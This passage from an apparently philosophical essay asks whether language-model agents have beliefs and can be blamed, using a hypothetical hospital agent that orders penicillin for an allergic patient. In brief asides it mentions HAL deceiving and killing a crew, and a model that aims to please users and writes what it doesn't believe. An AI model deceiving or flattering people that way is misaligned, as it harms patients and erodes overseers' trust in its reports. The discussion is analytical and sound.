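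One objection is that this shows only that irrational beliefs are hard to detect, since a thoroughly incoherent creature might have beliefs that no interpreter would ever work out. Davidson replies that we have no concept of belief apart from the beliefs a good interpreter would ascribe. Those who think that a belief is an inner representation with the right causal role reject this reply, because they do have another concept of belief. Without the reply, Davidson's argument concerns our evidence for beliefs and leaves open what beliefs are.

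If Davidson is right, one contradiction in the records wouldn't show that the hospital's agent lacked beliefs. It may have entered "no allergy found" in the chart but mentioned the allergy in a message to the doctor, and we could treat this as a lapse if it otherwise handled the patient's age, symptoms and test results consistently. But suppose its statements about her changed whenever someone rephrased a question, and its orders followed none of them. We would then have no grounds for ascribing one belief about her allergy rather than another, and Davidson would conclude that it had no such belief.

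In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson holds that to be rational is just to have beliefs, desires and other such attitudes, even if they are confused, contradictory or absurd. Only something with no such attitudes fails to be rational in this sense. Davidson declines to say whether dolphins are rational, or whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they come into being.

Davidson argues that a believer must have the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you check and find nothing. If you are surprised, you realise that your belief was false. Davidson thinks that this kind of surprise requires a belief about your earlier belief, and that nobody can have beliefs without being capable of such surprise. He denied that dogs have beliefs because he thought that only creatures with language have the concept of belief.

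How demanding this requirement is depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Adina Roskies distinguishes a robust concept of belief from a more deflationary one. She finds nothing in Davidson's account of how thoughts get their content that requires the robust version. On the deflationary reading, a believer may need only some grasp of the difference between how things seem to it and how they are.

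A dog may be surprised to find its bowl empty, but it can't say so. Language models pose the opposite problem. The hospital's agent can easily write "I had assumed there was no allergy, but this note shows otherwise", though the sentence may not reflect any grasp of the difference between what the agent assumed and what is true. It would be some evidence of that grasp if the agent also cancelled its order. If it left the order in place, it would be no closer than the dog to meeting Davidson's condition.

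### Dennett and the intentional stance

Under Daniel Dennett's version of the rationality constraint, many more things count as believers. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), quotes Dennett's instructions for taking what he calls the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. If it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way, a phrase List quotes from Dennett, then it is an intentional system, a thing with beliefs and desires. This is interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to be well explained and predicted by ascribing them. Dennett's version requires rationality because we predict what the thing will do from what it ought to believe and do.

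A chess computer counts as an agent with beliefs, but a volcano doesn't, since we predict it better from physics. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (2020) discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took a pawn on another part of the board. Nobody else had worked out that it had time to do so. Dennett explains the move by ascribing to Deep Blue beliefs about the position and a desire to win. He also credits the victory to Deep Blue rather than its designers, just as we credit Kasparov rather than his teachers when he wins.

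But Dennett denies that Deep Blue has full moral responsibility. His essay, which first appeared in 1997 as *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, compares Deep Blue with HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. Emotion isn't necessary, since the law doesn't excuse murderers for lacking it. Deep Blue has simple versions of purposes and beliefs, but because it only plays chess, the only wrong it could do is cheat, and it can't even consider cheating.

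Dennett thinks that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, so giving Deep Blue more to do would not be enough. A higher-order intentional system has beliefs about its own beliefs, desires about its desires, and so on. Deep Blue avoids searching the same branch of possible moves twice, but its designers built this policy in, and it can't examine or change the way it evaluates positions. HAL, by contrast, remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, so he both reacts to the situation and recognises that it is new to him. He also admits that he can't put certain suspicions out of his mind. A system that can monitor and criticise itself in this way can learn from others' criticism.

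Such a system can also deceive. HAL tells the crew that he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett observes that HAL could mean this only if he could also say it without meaning it. As Vogt (2024) explains in *Do AIs have beliefs?*, Bernard Williams had earlier imagined a machine that answers questions but can't be insincere, and he allowed it only a lesser kind of belief, which he called a "B-state". Williams therefore treats the ability to be insincere as a mark of human belief. Dennett ascribes beliefs to Deep Blue even though it lacks this ability, which he connects with the further capacities that responsibility requires.

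Dennett adds that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, though not much, since we don't excuse people merely for being bad at imagining what others go through. It must also be open to reasons, meaning that new evidence and rational persuasion can move it. This is how he distinguishes education from brainwashing, which can leave a person unable to think for himself. So on Dennett's view, the developers' training wouldn't excuse the hospital's agent unless it had left the agent unable to respond to evidence that ought to change its mind.

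The hospital's agent comes closer to HAL than Deep Blue did. It can write that its search may have missed older records and that it should look again, which resembles a belief about its own reliability. If it then looks again because of what it wrote, an interpretationist has grounds for ascribing a higher-order belief. Those grounds disappear if the agent writes such remarks in every job and searches no differently afterwards, because the remarks then explain nothing about its behaviour.

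### Irrational believers

Psychologists have found much evidence that people reason badly. In an experiment that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4.

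Stephen Stich appealed to results like this in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). He also cited studies in which people kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was bogus. In one study, experimenters scored people on how well they distinguished real suicide notes from fakes, and later revealed that they had invented the scores. The participants still rated their ability in line with those scores. These people clearly had beliefs, so having beliefs does not require reasoning as logic and probability theory recommend.

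Dennett and Stich disagreed about a simpler case, in which a boy selling lemonade at twelve cents a glass takes a quarter and gives back eleven cents instead of thirteen. Stich thinks we can easily describe and explain such mistakes in terms of the boy's beliefs. Dennett replies that when we try to say exactly what the boy believed, we find several candidates and may have no way to choose between them. The boy may have been wrong about the value of a coin, the price or the result of the subtraction. Dennett concludes that descriptions in terms of belief become indeterminate where rationality breaks down. The entry "no allergy found" raises the same difficulty. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about what the agent believed when it wrote the entry.

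Stich offers another explanation of how we ascribe beliefs. We compare others with ourselves, and we understand their mistakes if we can imagine making them. On this account, the hospital's agent would be hard to interpret because its mistakes are unlike ours, even if they are no more irrational. A tired doctor might overlook a two-year-old note, and we can easily imagine doing the same. It is much harder to imagine overlooking the note only when it appears after a table, as the agent might.

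Lisa Bortolotti extends the argument to delusions in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The claim conflicts with much else that they accept, and evidence rarely shifts it. Many also don't do what one would expect, such as search for the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs but something closer to imagination. Bortolotti replies that prejudices and superstitions have the same faults, usually in a milder form, and we call those beliefs. Delusions also help explain what people do and say. She concludes that we can ascribe beliefs to someone who breaks norms of rationality, even badly.

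These cases refute any demand for near-perfect rationality, but they less clearly refute Davidson. He accepts that people can miss conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and he requires only a background of coherent beliefs. A man who thinks an impostor has replaced his wife still believes that he has a wife, that she looks like the woman in front of him, and that one person can't be two. We understand his delusion because so much else about him makes sense. Neither Stich nor Bortolotti gives an example of someone whose states are incoherent throughout. The hospital's agent could therefore have an irrational belief about one patient, as long as it had enough coherent beliefs about other things.

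### Does interpretationism allow too many believers?

DeVita, by contrast, objects that interpretationism is too permissive. We can explain what a robot vacuum cleaner does by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this describes nothing real about the machine. He says the same about claims that Deep Blue knows how to play chess or that a language model wants to answer a question. In his view, words such as "believe" and "want" refer to the psychology and brain states of living things, so they mislead us when we apply them to systems built so differently.

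This assumes that belief is a particular kind of brain state, which Dennett denies. Interpretationists can also exclude some machines from having beliefs without appealing to neuroscience. Ascribing desires to the vacuum cleaner tells us little that we couldn't learn from its instruction manual. Taking the intentional stance toward the spreadsheet with the faulty formula would lead us to predict the wrong order. A rational agent with those figures for its credences, and the goal of avoiding harm, would order the safer antibiotic, but the spreadsheet orders the more dangerous one, as we could predict from its formula.

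But the same reasoning gives an interpretationist a standing reason to attribute harmful behaviour to ignorance, which can excuse it. Suppose the hospital's agent has always acted as if its goal were to help patients, and it now orders penicillin for someone who is allergic to it. The order makes most sense if the agent didn't believe she was allergic, which would give it an excuse. We could instead say that it believed she was allergic and wanted to harm her, but this would make its previous behaviour harder to explain. We often give people the benefit of the doubt in the same way, though we can usually appeal to their longer history and more familiar motives.

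According to DeVita, David Chalmers proposes a compromise in which we ascribe "quasi-beliefs" to a language model if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs, and leave open whether these are genuine beliefs. DeVita finds such explanations hollow because they could miss rich internal states unlike anything in human psychology. He prefers to describe how a query, the information in the system and its output are related, adding a number from 0 to 1 for certainty where the state resembles belief. This avoids psychological words, but we would still need to know whether the number plays the same role in the system as a credence does in a person.

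List accepts the intentional stance as a test for agency but not as a definition of it. He thinks that if we can interpret something as an agent, that is good evidence that it has representational and motivational states and acts on them. Having those states is what makes it an agent, and further investigation could show that it lacks them. On this view, engineers who examined the inside of the hospital's agent could overturn an interpretation that fitted all its behaviour. On Dennett's view, what they found would matter only if it led to better predictions.

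### Beliefs that evidence can change

Grace Helton defends a weaker constraint in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. She argues that people ought to revise their beliefs when they have relevant evidence against them, and that they can be obliged to do this only if they are able to, given their present psychological mechanisms and skills. She concludes that if someone can't revise a state in response to evidence, it isn't a belief, though it may be a supposition or a pretence.

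Helton requires that believers be able to revise their beliefs in response to evidence, but they may fail to use that ability. The participants who clung to the invented scores would count as believers as long as they could have reconsidered. Some delusions might not meet this requirement, so Helton and Bortolotti may disagree about whether those are beliefs. However, some patients do give up their delusions in therapy that encourages them to examine the evidence. Helton also doesn't require overall coherence. A system could contradict itself in many places and still have a belief about one patient's allergy, if evidence about the allergy could change that belief.

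Engineers could test the hospital's agent for something like this ability by running it with and without the clinic's note, or with a later note reporting a negative allergy test. It would be a good sign if the agent's answers and orders changed together and in the right direction. It would not count if the agent changed its answer because a doctor repeated a false claim more firmly, since it would then be responding to pressure rather than evidence.

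The fixed weights of a language model complicate the result. If the agent accepts a correction during one job and has no separate memory, it will start the next job as though nobody had corrected it. But a man with severe amnesia may change his mind in the morning and forget by the afternoon that he did, and we would still say that he revised his belief. By the same reasoning, the agent might revise a belief about a patient while she is under discussion, even though it can't permanently change what it learned in training.

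### Irrational and arational systems

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms of rationality that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. We therefore have to ask whether a language model has states to which the norms apply before we ask how well it complies with them.

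Hofweber and colleagues also separate two meanings of "rational". Engineers may call a system rational if it does what it is supposed to do, regardless of how. In the sense that matters here, a system is rational only if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs. A program that always ordered the right antibiotic could be rational in the engineers' sense but arational in the other. They point out that we would then have to explain and predict its behaviour quite differently from a person's.

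To tell whether a system is irrational or arational, it helps to see how it responds when someone points out a contradiction in its output. The number of contradictions doesn't tell us, since a printer with two conflicting documents in its queue will print both without being irrational. If a doctor tells the hospital's agent that its chart entry contradicts the clinic's note, and the agent corrects the entry and reconsiders the order, then the consistency of its claims apparently affects what it does. This is some evidence that norms of coherence apply to the agent and that it had broken one. A later section reports how consistent researchers have found the models to be.

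The distinction matters because criticism makes sense only where a norm applies. If the hospital's agent is arational, we can repair it or stop using it, but we can't accuse it of ignoring the evidence. It would be exempt from blame, as a valve is. If it is irrational, we can say it ought to have taken the note into account, and we can sensibly ask whether its ignorance was culpable. Capacity views depend on this, because on these views, people are blameworthy for failing to notice what they should have noticed.

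Rational criticism is still much weaker than moral blame. A child who adds up a column of figures wrongly ought to correct her mistake, but nobody need resent her for it. Serious irrationality can also reduce an adult's responsibility. Dennett suggests that HAL might have a defence if the strain of the mission had caused something like a breakdown. A person in that state may have many beliefs about what he is doing and yet be too disturbed for us to blame him fully. So a system could be rational enough to have beliefs but not rational enough to deserve blame for acting on them.

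### Agents without beliefs

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to do without minds altogether in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct external cause.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

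Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how much detail we consider, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. A nurse who sees only the hospital agent's orders could count it as adaptable, because it treats patients differently after someone corrects it and so seems to learn during a job. An engineer who also sees the input and the fixed weights might not, because the agent follows the same rule throughout and only the text it receives changes.

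For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause moral good or evil. The hospital's agent would easily qualify, whether or not it has beliefs. But they distinguish accountability from responsibility and claim only that artificial agents can be accountable. Here "accountable" means roughly that the agent is the source of the harm. Unlike the earlier use of the word in the case of the patient's family, it doesn't imply that anyone could fittingly resent the agent. Floridi and Sanders suggest that we could respond to a harmful program by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it. Like retraining, these responses would make sense whether or not the program was to blame. Their account helps identify which part of a system to stop or correct, but it doesn't settle whether the system is to blame.

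List asks for more than this, since his agents must have beliefs and goals, but they needn't be alive. He compares AI systems with group agents such as companies and states. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and governments do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them. List argues that if we can't explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking that it really has that property. By this test, Microsoft is an agent in its own right, but the pedestrians on a street are not, because treating them as one agent would explain nothing. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

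We already hold some group agents responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. The courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and List thinks the company itself should have borne some of the blame. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't also bear blame. Designers help to shape an AI system much as parents help to shape their children, and we don't normally blame parents for what their adult children do.

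In List's view, an entity must have knowledge and control to be fit to be held responsible, much as the epistemic and control conditions require. It must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Animals have beliefs and goals but fail this last condition. List doesn't argue that machines must be responsible because we would otherwise have nobody to blame. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it causes, even when few people are responsible for that damage. Vogt makes the same point about AI.

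List thinks well-run companies can meet this requirement because they have ethics committees and other procedures for deciding what is permissible and acting on the decision. Philip Pettit calls such companies "conversable", meaning that we can challenge them with moral reasons and expect moral reasons in reply. One could object that a company is conversable only because its members are, and an AI system has no members. List replies that different mechanisms might produce the same ability, just as different mechanisms produce agency. A machine might therefore be conversable, but companies are not an example of conversability without human members.

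List wrote before chatbots built on large language models came into general use, and he didn't claim that truly conversable AI systems existed. The hospital's agent can now discuss at length whether it was permissible to order the drug without checking the outside records. To meet List's condition, it would also have to act on its answer. If it agrees that it should always check but then doesn't check the next patient's records, it has produced a moral judgement that doesn't affect what it does.

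## Do language models have inner states or dispositions that amount to beliefs?

An interpretationist would decide what the hospital's agent believes by asking which beliefs would best explain its behaviour. Many philosophers disagree with this account of belief. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role, so they would want to look inside the agent. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react as if it were true, so they would want to know what the agent would do in many other situations.

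### What it takes to represent something

Representationalists need to explain what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another. They commonly appeal to four conditions, often in combination:

- Informational: the state must carry information about the thing, usually by making its presence more probable. Smoke carries information about fire in this way.
- Causal: the state must help to produce the system's behaviour. A thermostat's reading does this when it switches the heating on.
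- Structural: relations among the system's states must mirror relations among the things they represent. Towns that are close together on a map are close together on the ground.
- Teleosemantic: the state must have the function of tracking the thing, usually because evolution or learning favoured it for doing so. A frog's brain has a state that evolved to detect flies.

The teleosemantic condition helps explain how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner point out that if bees sometimes trigger the frog's state too, a simple causal theory implies that the state represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. If the state's function is to detect flies, a frog that snaps at a bee has made an error. In the penicillin case, the entry "no allergy found" could be an honest mistake only if the agent has states that can be false.

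Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models meet all four conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are programs that predict some feature from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, so the activity carried information about the board.

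A probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, in which case the model need not have represented it. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a particular square. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, which suggests the model was using this information.

For the structural condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, which had processed only text. Given a few examples matching names of reds with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues. Its states for colours therefore seem to be related to each other in the way the colours are. For the teleosemantic condition, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike mutations, adjustments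 to weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters.

They also consider a condition from Jerry Fodor, that a system's representations must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and that it activated possible rhymes before writing the line of verse that led up to them. Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by a hidden process, and the models' internal activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This pattern looks much like a credence, and it is a better candidate for the probability in Beckers's formula than the chance that the next word is "no".

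Some researchers, however, think Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Vafa and colleagues found that models can perform well on a task even when their internal representation of it is not very coherent. The list of moves also fully determines an Othello board, whereas a patient's file may be wrong about her allergy. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Their evidence makes it hard to claim that language models represent nothing, but it doesn't show whether the hospital's agent represented this patient's allergy.

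### From representation to action

Representing something is not enough for having beliefs about it, since a map represents a town but has no beliefs. Most theories also require that beliefs, together with desires, guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act.

Some of the evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behavior of newer agents more striking. Coding agents break a large task into parts, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the code contains an error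 and wants to fix it.

There are several reasons to be cautious about inferring an AI agent's beliefs from its behavior. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Pre-training, fine-tuning and the prompt may also give an agent conflicting tendencies rather than a coherent set of goals. The point about instructions seems the weakest, because a junior doctor also pursues goals that other people set. The conflicting tendencies are more worrying, because if a medical agent has no settled goal of protecting patients, we can't infer much about its beliefs from the drugs it orders.

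Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, since a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the model sometimes writes what it doesn't believe. This second reply needs independent support. Otherwise we could explain away any contradiction as a lie, and we could infer nothing about what an agent believed from its statement "no allergy found".

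The philosopher Keith Frankish argued in 2024 that chatbots have a vast number of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play a game of giving cooperative replies. On this view, a chatbot that recommends penicillin isn't trying to help anyone, just as a chess computer isn't trying to impress its opponent. An AI agent that places orders is harder to describe this way, because its actions have effects outside the conversation and it may check whether they worked.

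Goldstein and Levinstein agree that a model with fixed weights can still revise beliefs during a session, as Helton's account requires. They locate a model's dispositional representations in its weights and its occurrent ones in the activity that a prompt produces. Since only the activity changes as new evidence arrives, a model could have occurrent beliefs even if nothing in its weights counts as a belief. Oddly, the hospital's agent could then believe that this patient is allergic, but what it learned in training about the dangers of penicillin wouldn't be a belief until something in the job activated it.

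On one view, it is easier to answer whether language models have beliefs if representationalism is true. Researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain, and may eventually work out what role its representations play.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. In his version, these are facts about the person's dispositions to behave in certain ways, have certain experiences, and form further conclusions and intentions. He thinks no discovery about a system's deep workings could settle whether it has beliefs.

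A nurse who believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin will say so if a doctor asks, choose another drug, feel alarmed if she sees a colleague preparing penicillin, and conclude that related drugs are unsafe too. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, which consist in patterns of dispositions like these. An extravert's brain explains why she is outgoing, but a creature with a very different brain could be just as extraverted if it had the same dispositions.

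The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous wears them to repel a suitor. Similarly, a nurse who wanted to kill her patient might choose penicillin because she believed the patient was allergic to it. A single order for penicillin therefore can't prove that the hospital's agent didn't believe the patient was allergic.

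Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a scientific account of belief should describe its underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel answers that this would give us a science of belief in humans or mammals, which we couldn't use to judge aliens or machines. He imagines two friends who act, feel and reason alike but have different internal architectures. If we said only one had beliefs, he argues, we would need another word for what they have in common, and we would use that word far more often.

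Because his full account includes conscious experience, a system with no experiences could be at best an in-between case of a believer. To avoid waiting for an answer about machine consciousness, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*", which has the same behavioural requirements but no commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* in some claim if it shows a stable pattern of this kind:

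- It consistently states the claim, or something equivalent, when someone asks about it directly.
- It often states the claim when it is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it or denies its obvious consequences.
- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps these dispositions unless it receives evidence against the claim.

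Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 generally fell short of his conditions for belief*. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he thought that models handled common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, well enough to have beliefs* about it. Newer models may not make the same mistakes. His conditions apply to them claim by claim, so a model might have a belief* about Paris but none about manganese.

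He expects such language to be hard to avoid once robots work alongside us. Suppose a nursing robot normally fetches pills from a certain drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. If it goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills, we will naturally say that it thought they were there, and most people will forget and leave out the asterisk.

### The penicillin order on both accounts

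A representationalist could investigate what the hospital's agent believed by adapting a method that Millière and Buckner describe for grammatical errors. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can use a probe to check whether its internal state represented the subject as plural. They can then change that state and see whether the model writes a singular verb.

Engineers could use the same method to look for a state that tracks whether a patient is allergic. If this state indicated "no allergy" when the agent placed the order, and switching it to "allergy" made the agent choose another drug, then the agent probably acted on a false representation. A representationalist could reasonably call this an honest mistake. If the state already indicated an allergy, the agent wasn't simply ignorant, and the engineers would have to find out why the state didn't prevent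 the order.

A dispositionalist could test the agent without examining its internals by running it many times on the same file. She would ask it about allergies, have it choose between antibiotics, and see whether it treated amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, as unsafe. If it reliably reported the allergy and avoided both drugs, it had a belief* that the patient was allergic, and its order for penicillin was a lapse. If it usually ordered penicillin and told doctors that there was no allergy, it had no such belief*.

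The two methods will often give the same result, since an inner state that tracks the allergy would normally produce the right dispositions. They can give different results if the agent has a state that registers the allergy and shapes the summary it writes for the ward, but has almost no effect on its orders or its answers to doctors. A representationalist could say that the agent believes the patient is allergic but often fails to use this belief, as people fail to recall things they have learned. Schwitzgebel would have to call this an in-between case or deny that the agent has the belief at all.

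Alternatively, the agent might say and do the right things in every test, but engineers might find no state that represents the allergy, only many separate rules that each link certain phrases in a file to a certain kind of output. Schwitzgebel would still ascribe the belief*, because low-level architecture doesn't matter to him. A representationalist such as Fodor would probably refuse.

If a barely used inner state counts as a belief, the agent believed the patient was allergic when it ordered the drug, so it can't straightforwardly use ignorance as an excuse. If belief requires the wider pattern, it can still plead ignorance. But the agent needs an excuse only if it is open to blame, and neither account of belief settles whether it is.

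### Parrots, dictionaries and memorised answers

Some sceptics think that language models can't have beliefs on any reasonable account. Bender and colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they string words together according to statistical patterns without understanding the words. These sceptics argue that pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, so we have no reason to expect it to represent anything else.

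Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model will continue a physics textbook better if it has some grasp of physics, and Othello-GPT apparently represents a board because this helps it predict moves. They add that people also learn a lot by picking up patterns. These replies defeat the claim that prediction rules out representation, but they don't show which things a model represents. Training might favour states that track what people usually write about penicillin rather than what the drug does. Millière and Buckner mention Mollo and Millière's proposal that fine-tuning on human preferences can give a model's states the function of tracking the world, though this leaves open whether those states also aim at truth.

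A different objection is that a model trained on text alone lacks sensory grounding. It seems to be in the position of someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language she doesn't know and finds only more words she doesn't know. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders in small talk. When the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks for help, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

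Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus can represent, but they deny that representing something requires perceiving it. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling pressure affects both. A capable system might also form hypotheses about what lies behind the text, as scientists do about things too small to see, though they admit there is little direct evidence that models do this. The objection also applies less easily to models that process images or control robots.

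In the penicillin case, a short causal chain connects the agent to the patient's allergy. A clinician wrote a note about the allergy, and the agent processed the note. A doctor who had never met the patient would rely on the same note, but she has seen people in shock and the agent hasn't. If the agent grasps the facts less well than she does, the reason is probably its understanding of "shock" rather than its connection to this patient.

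Other sceptics say that models simply store answers. Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up replies in a database of every possible exchange. Real models aren't like this. Millière and Buckner note that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Othello-GPT did equally well on games that began with an opening move its developers had left out of training. Nanda and colleagues studied a model that learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. It first memorised the examples, then developed a general method and discarded the memorised answers.

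A more careful sceptic would say that models succeed on cases close to their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. This could explain the hospital agent's order even if it is wrong about models in general. The agent presumably couldn't have memorised this patient's allergy, because her file wasn't in its training data. But many of the texts it was trained on probably recommended penicillin for pneumonia. If it followed that pattern despite the note, its order reflects the usual treatment for pneumonia more than what it believed about this patient.

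### Shanahan on bare models and tools

In 2024, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan distinguished a bare language model from the larger system that developers build around it. He argued that even if a bare model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is", this isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model also continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and there is no fact for it to know in that case.

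Shanahan's main reason for denying that a bare language model has beliefs is that nothing checks its output against the world. The model completes sentences about the moon landing, Tolkien's Shire and a nursery rhyme in the same way. He thinks saying that it knows something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is. He allows that training may produce unexpected mechanisms, but denies that these could be sensitive to truth by themselves. Othello-GPT does more than his description suggests, since it has internal states that can be wrong about the board. But it has no way to detect when one of them is wrong.

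Shanahan argues that to have beliefs about the world we share, a system must be able to revise them in light of evidence from that world. A system that uses tools to consult outside sources and correct its claims comes closer to this, and he thinks the word "belief" is a little less misleading when applied to it. He still sees a large gap between such systems and people, who learn language through shared activities with other speakers.

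The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe partly meet the condition about evidence. When an agent runs its code and a test fails, the result comes from outside the model, and a good agent changes its plan. Software is an unusually favourable case, though, because errors often show up within seconds. The hospital's agent must rely mainly on what other people have written, and a drug's effects may appear only after the agent's job has ended.

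Access to evidence isn't enough for belief, either. The agent received the clinic's note and ordered penicillin anyway. If this was a rare lapse, the agent broadly meets Shanahan's condition. If its orders rarely depend on what its searches return, having tools doesn't make it any more of a believer than the bare model.

These agents do worse on learning from shared activity. Shanahan discusses a robot that uses a language model to choose household actions, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. He doubts that its talk amounts to belief in the full sense, partly because the model learned language from text alone. Agents that are pre-trained on text have the same history, whatever tools they later receive. But it isn't obvious why this history should matter if a system can now check and correct its claims. Shanahan himself says the nature of the finished model matters more than the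 process that produced it.

### Libraries and new names

If models have no beliefs, we need another explanation of how they produce so much meaningful text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops one called bibliotechnism. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it inherits its meaning from the original, even though the photocopier has no thoughts about him. On this view, language models also pass on meaning that people have created.

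Unlike photocopiers, however, models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the individual words get their meanings from the training data, and that the way a model combines them depends on that data being intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The words "no allergy found" could therefore be meaningful and false without the hospital's agent believing anything, just as a catalogue card can give the wrong location for a book without the library believing anything.

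The explanation is hard to apply when a model invents a name. In one of their examples, GPT-4 has to pick a historical figure and describe him under a new name, and it writes about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training data, so the model can't have copied the connection. Models can also draw pictures with typed characters and name the parts, which didn't exist until the model made them. The hospital's agent might do something similar if it labelled the patient's earlier reaction "Event A" and used the label throughout its notes.

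Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model supplies the missing reference by intending the name to refer. They also consider whether people could supply it. The user's intention seems unnecessary, since the name would seem to refer even if a machine had generated the prompt at random. If readers supplied the reference by interpreting the name, marks that the wind happened to leave in sand could refer too. Lederman and Mahowald defend their own suggestion on interpretationist grounds. We could in principle predict a model's output from its weights, but the calculation would be hopelessly long, whereas ascribing beliefs and intentions to the model lets us make easy and mostly accurate predictions.

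This solution will convince only those who already accept interpretationism. A representationalist would want to find an inner state that connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre and plays the role of an intention. Millière and Buckner also report Jessica Pepp's suggestion that a model might be able to have an object in mind without full beliefs or intentions about it. If she is right, naming something new takes more than a library's ability to reproduce text, but it doesn't require the full beliefs and intentions of a librarian.

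### Shevlin's three frameworks

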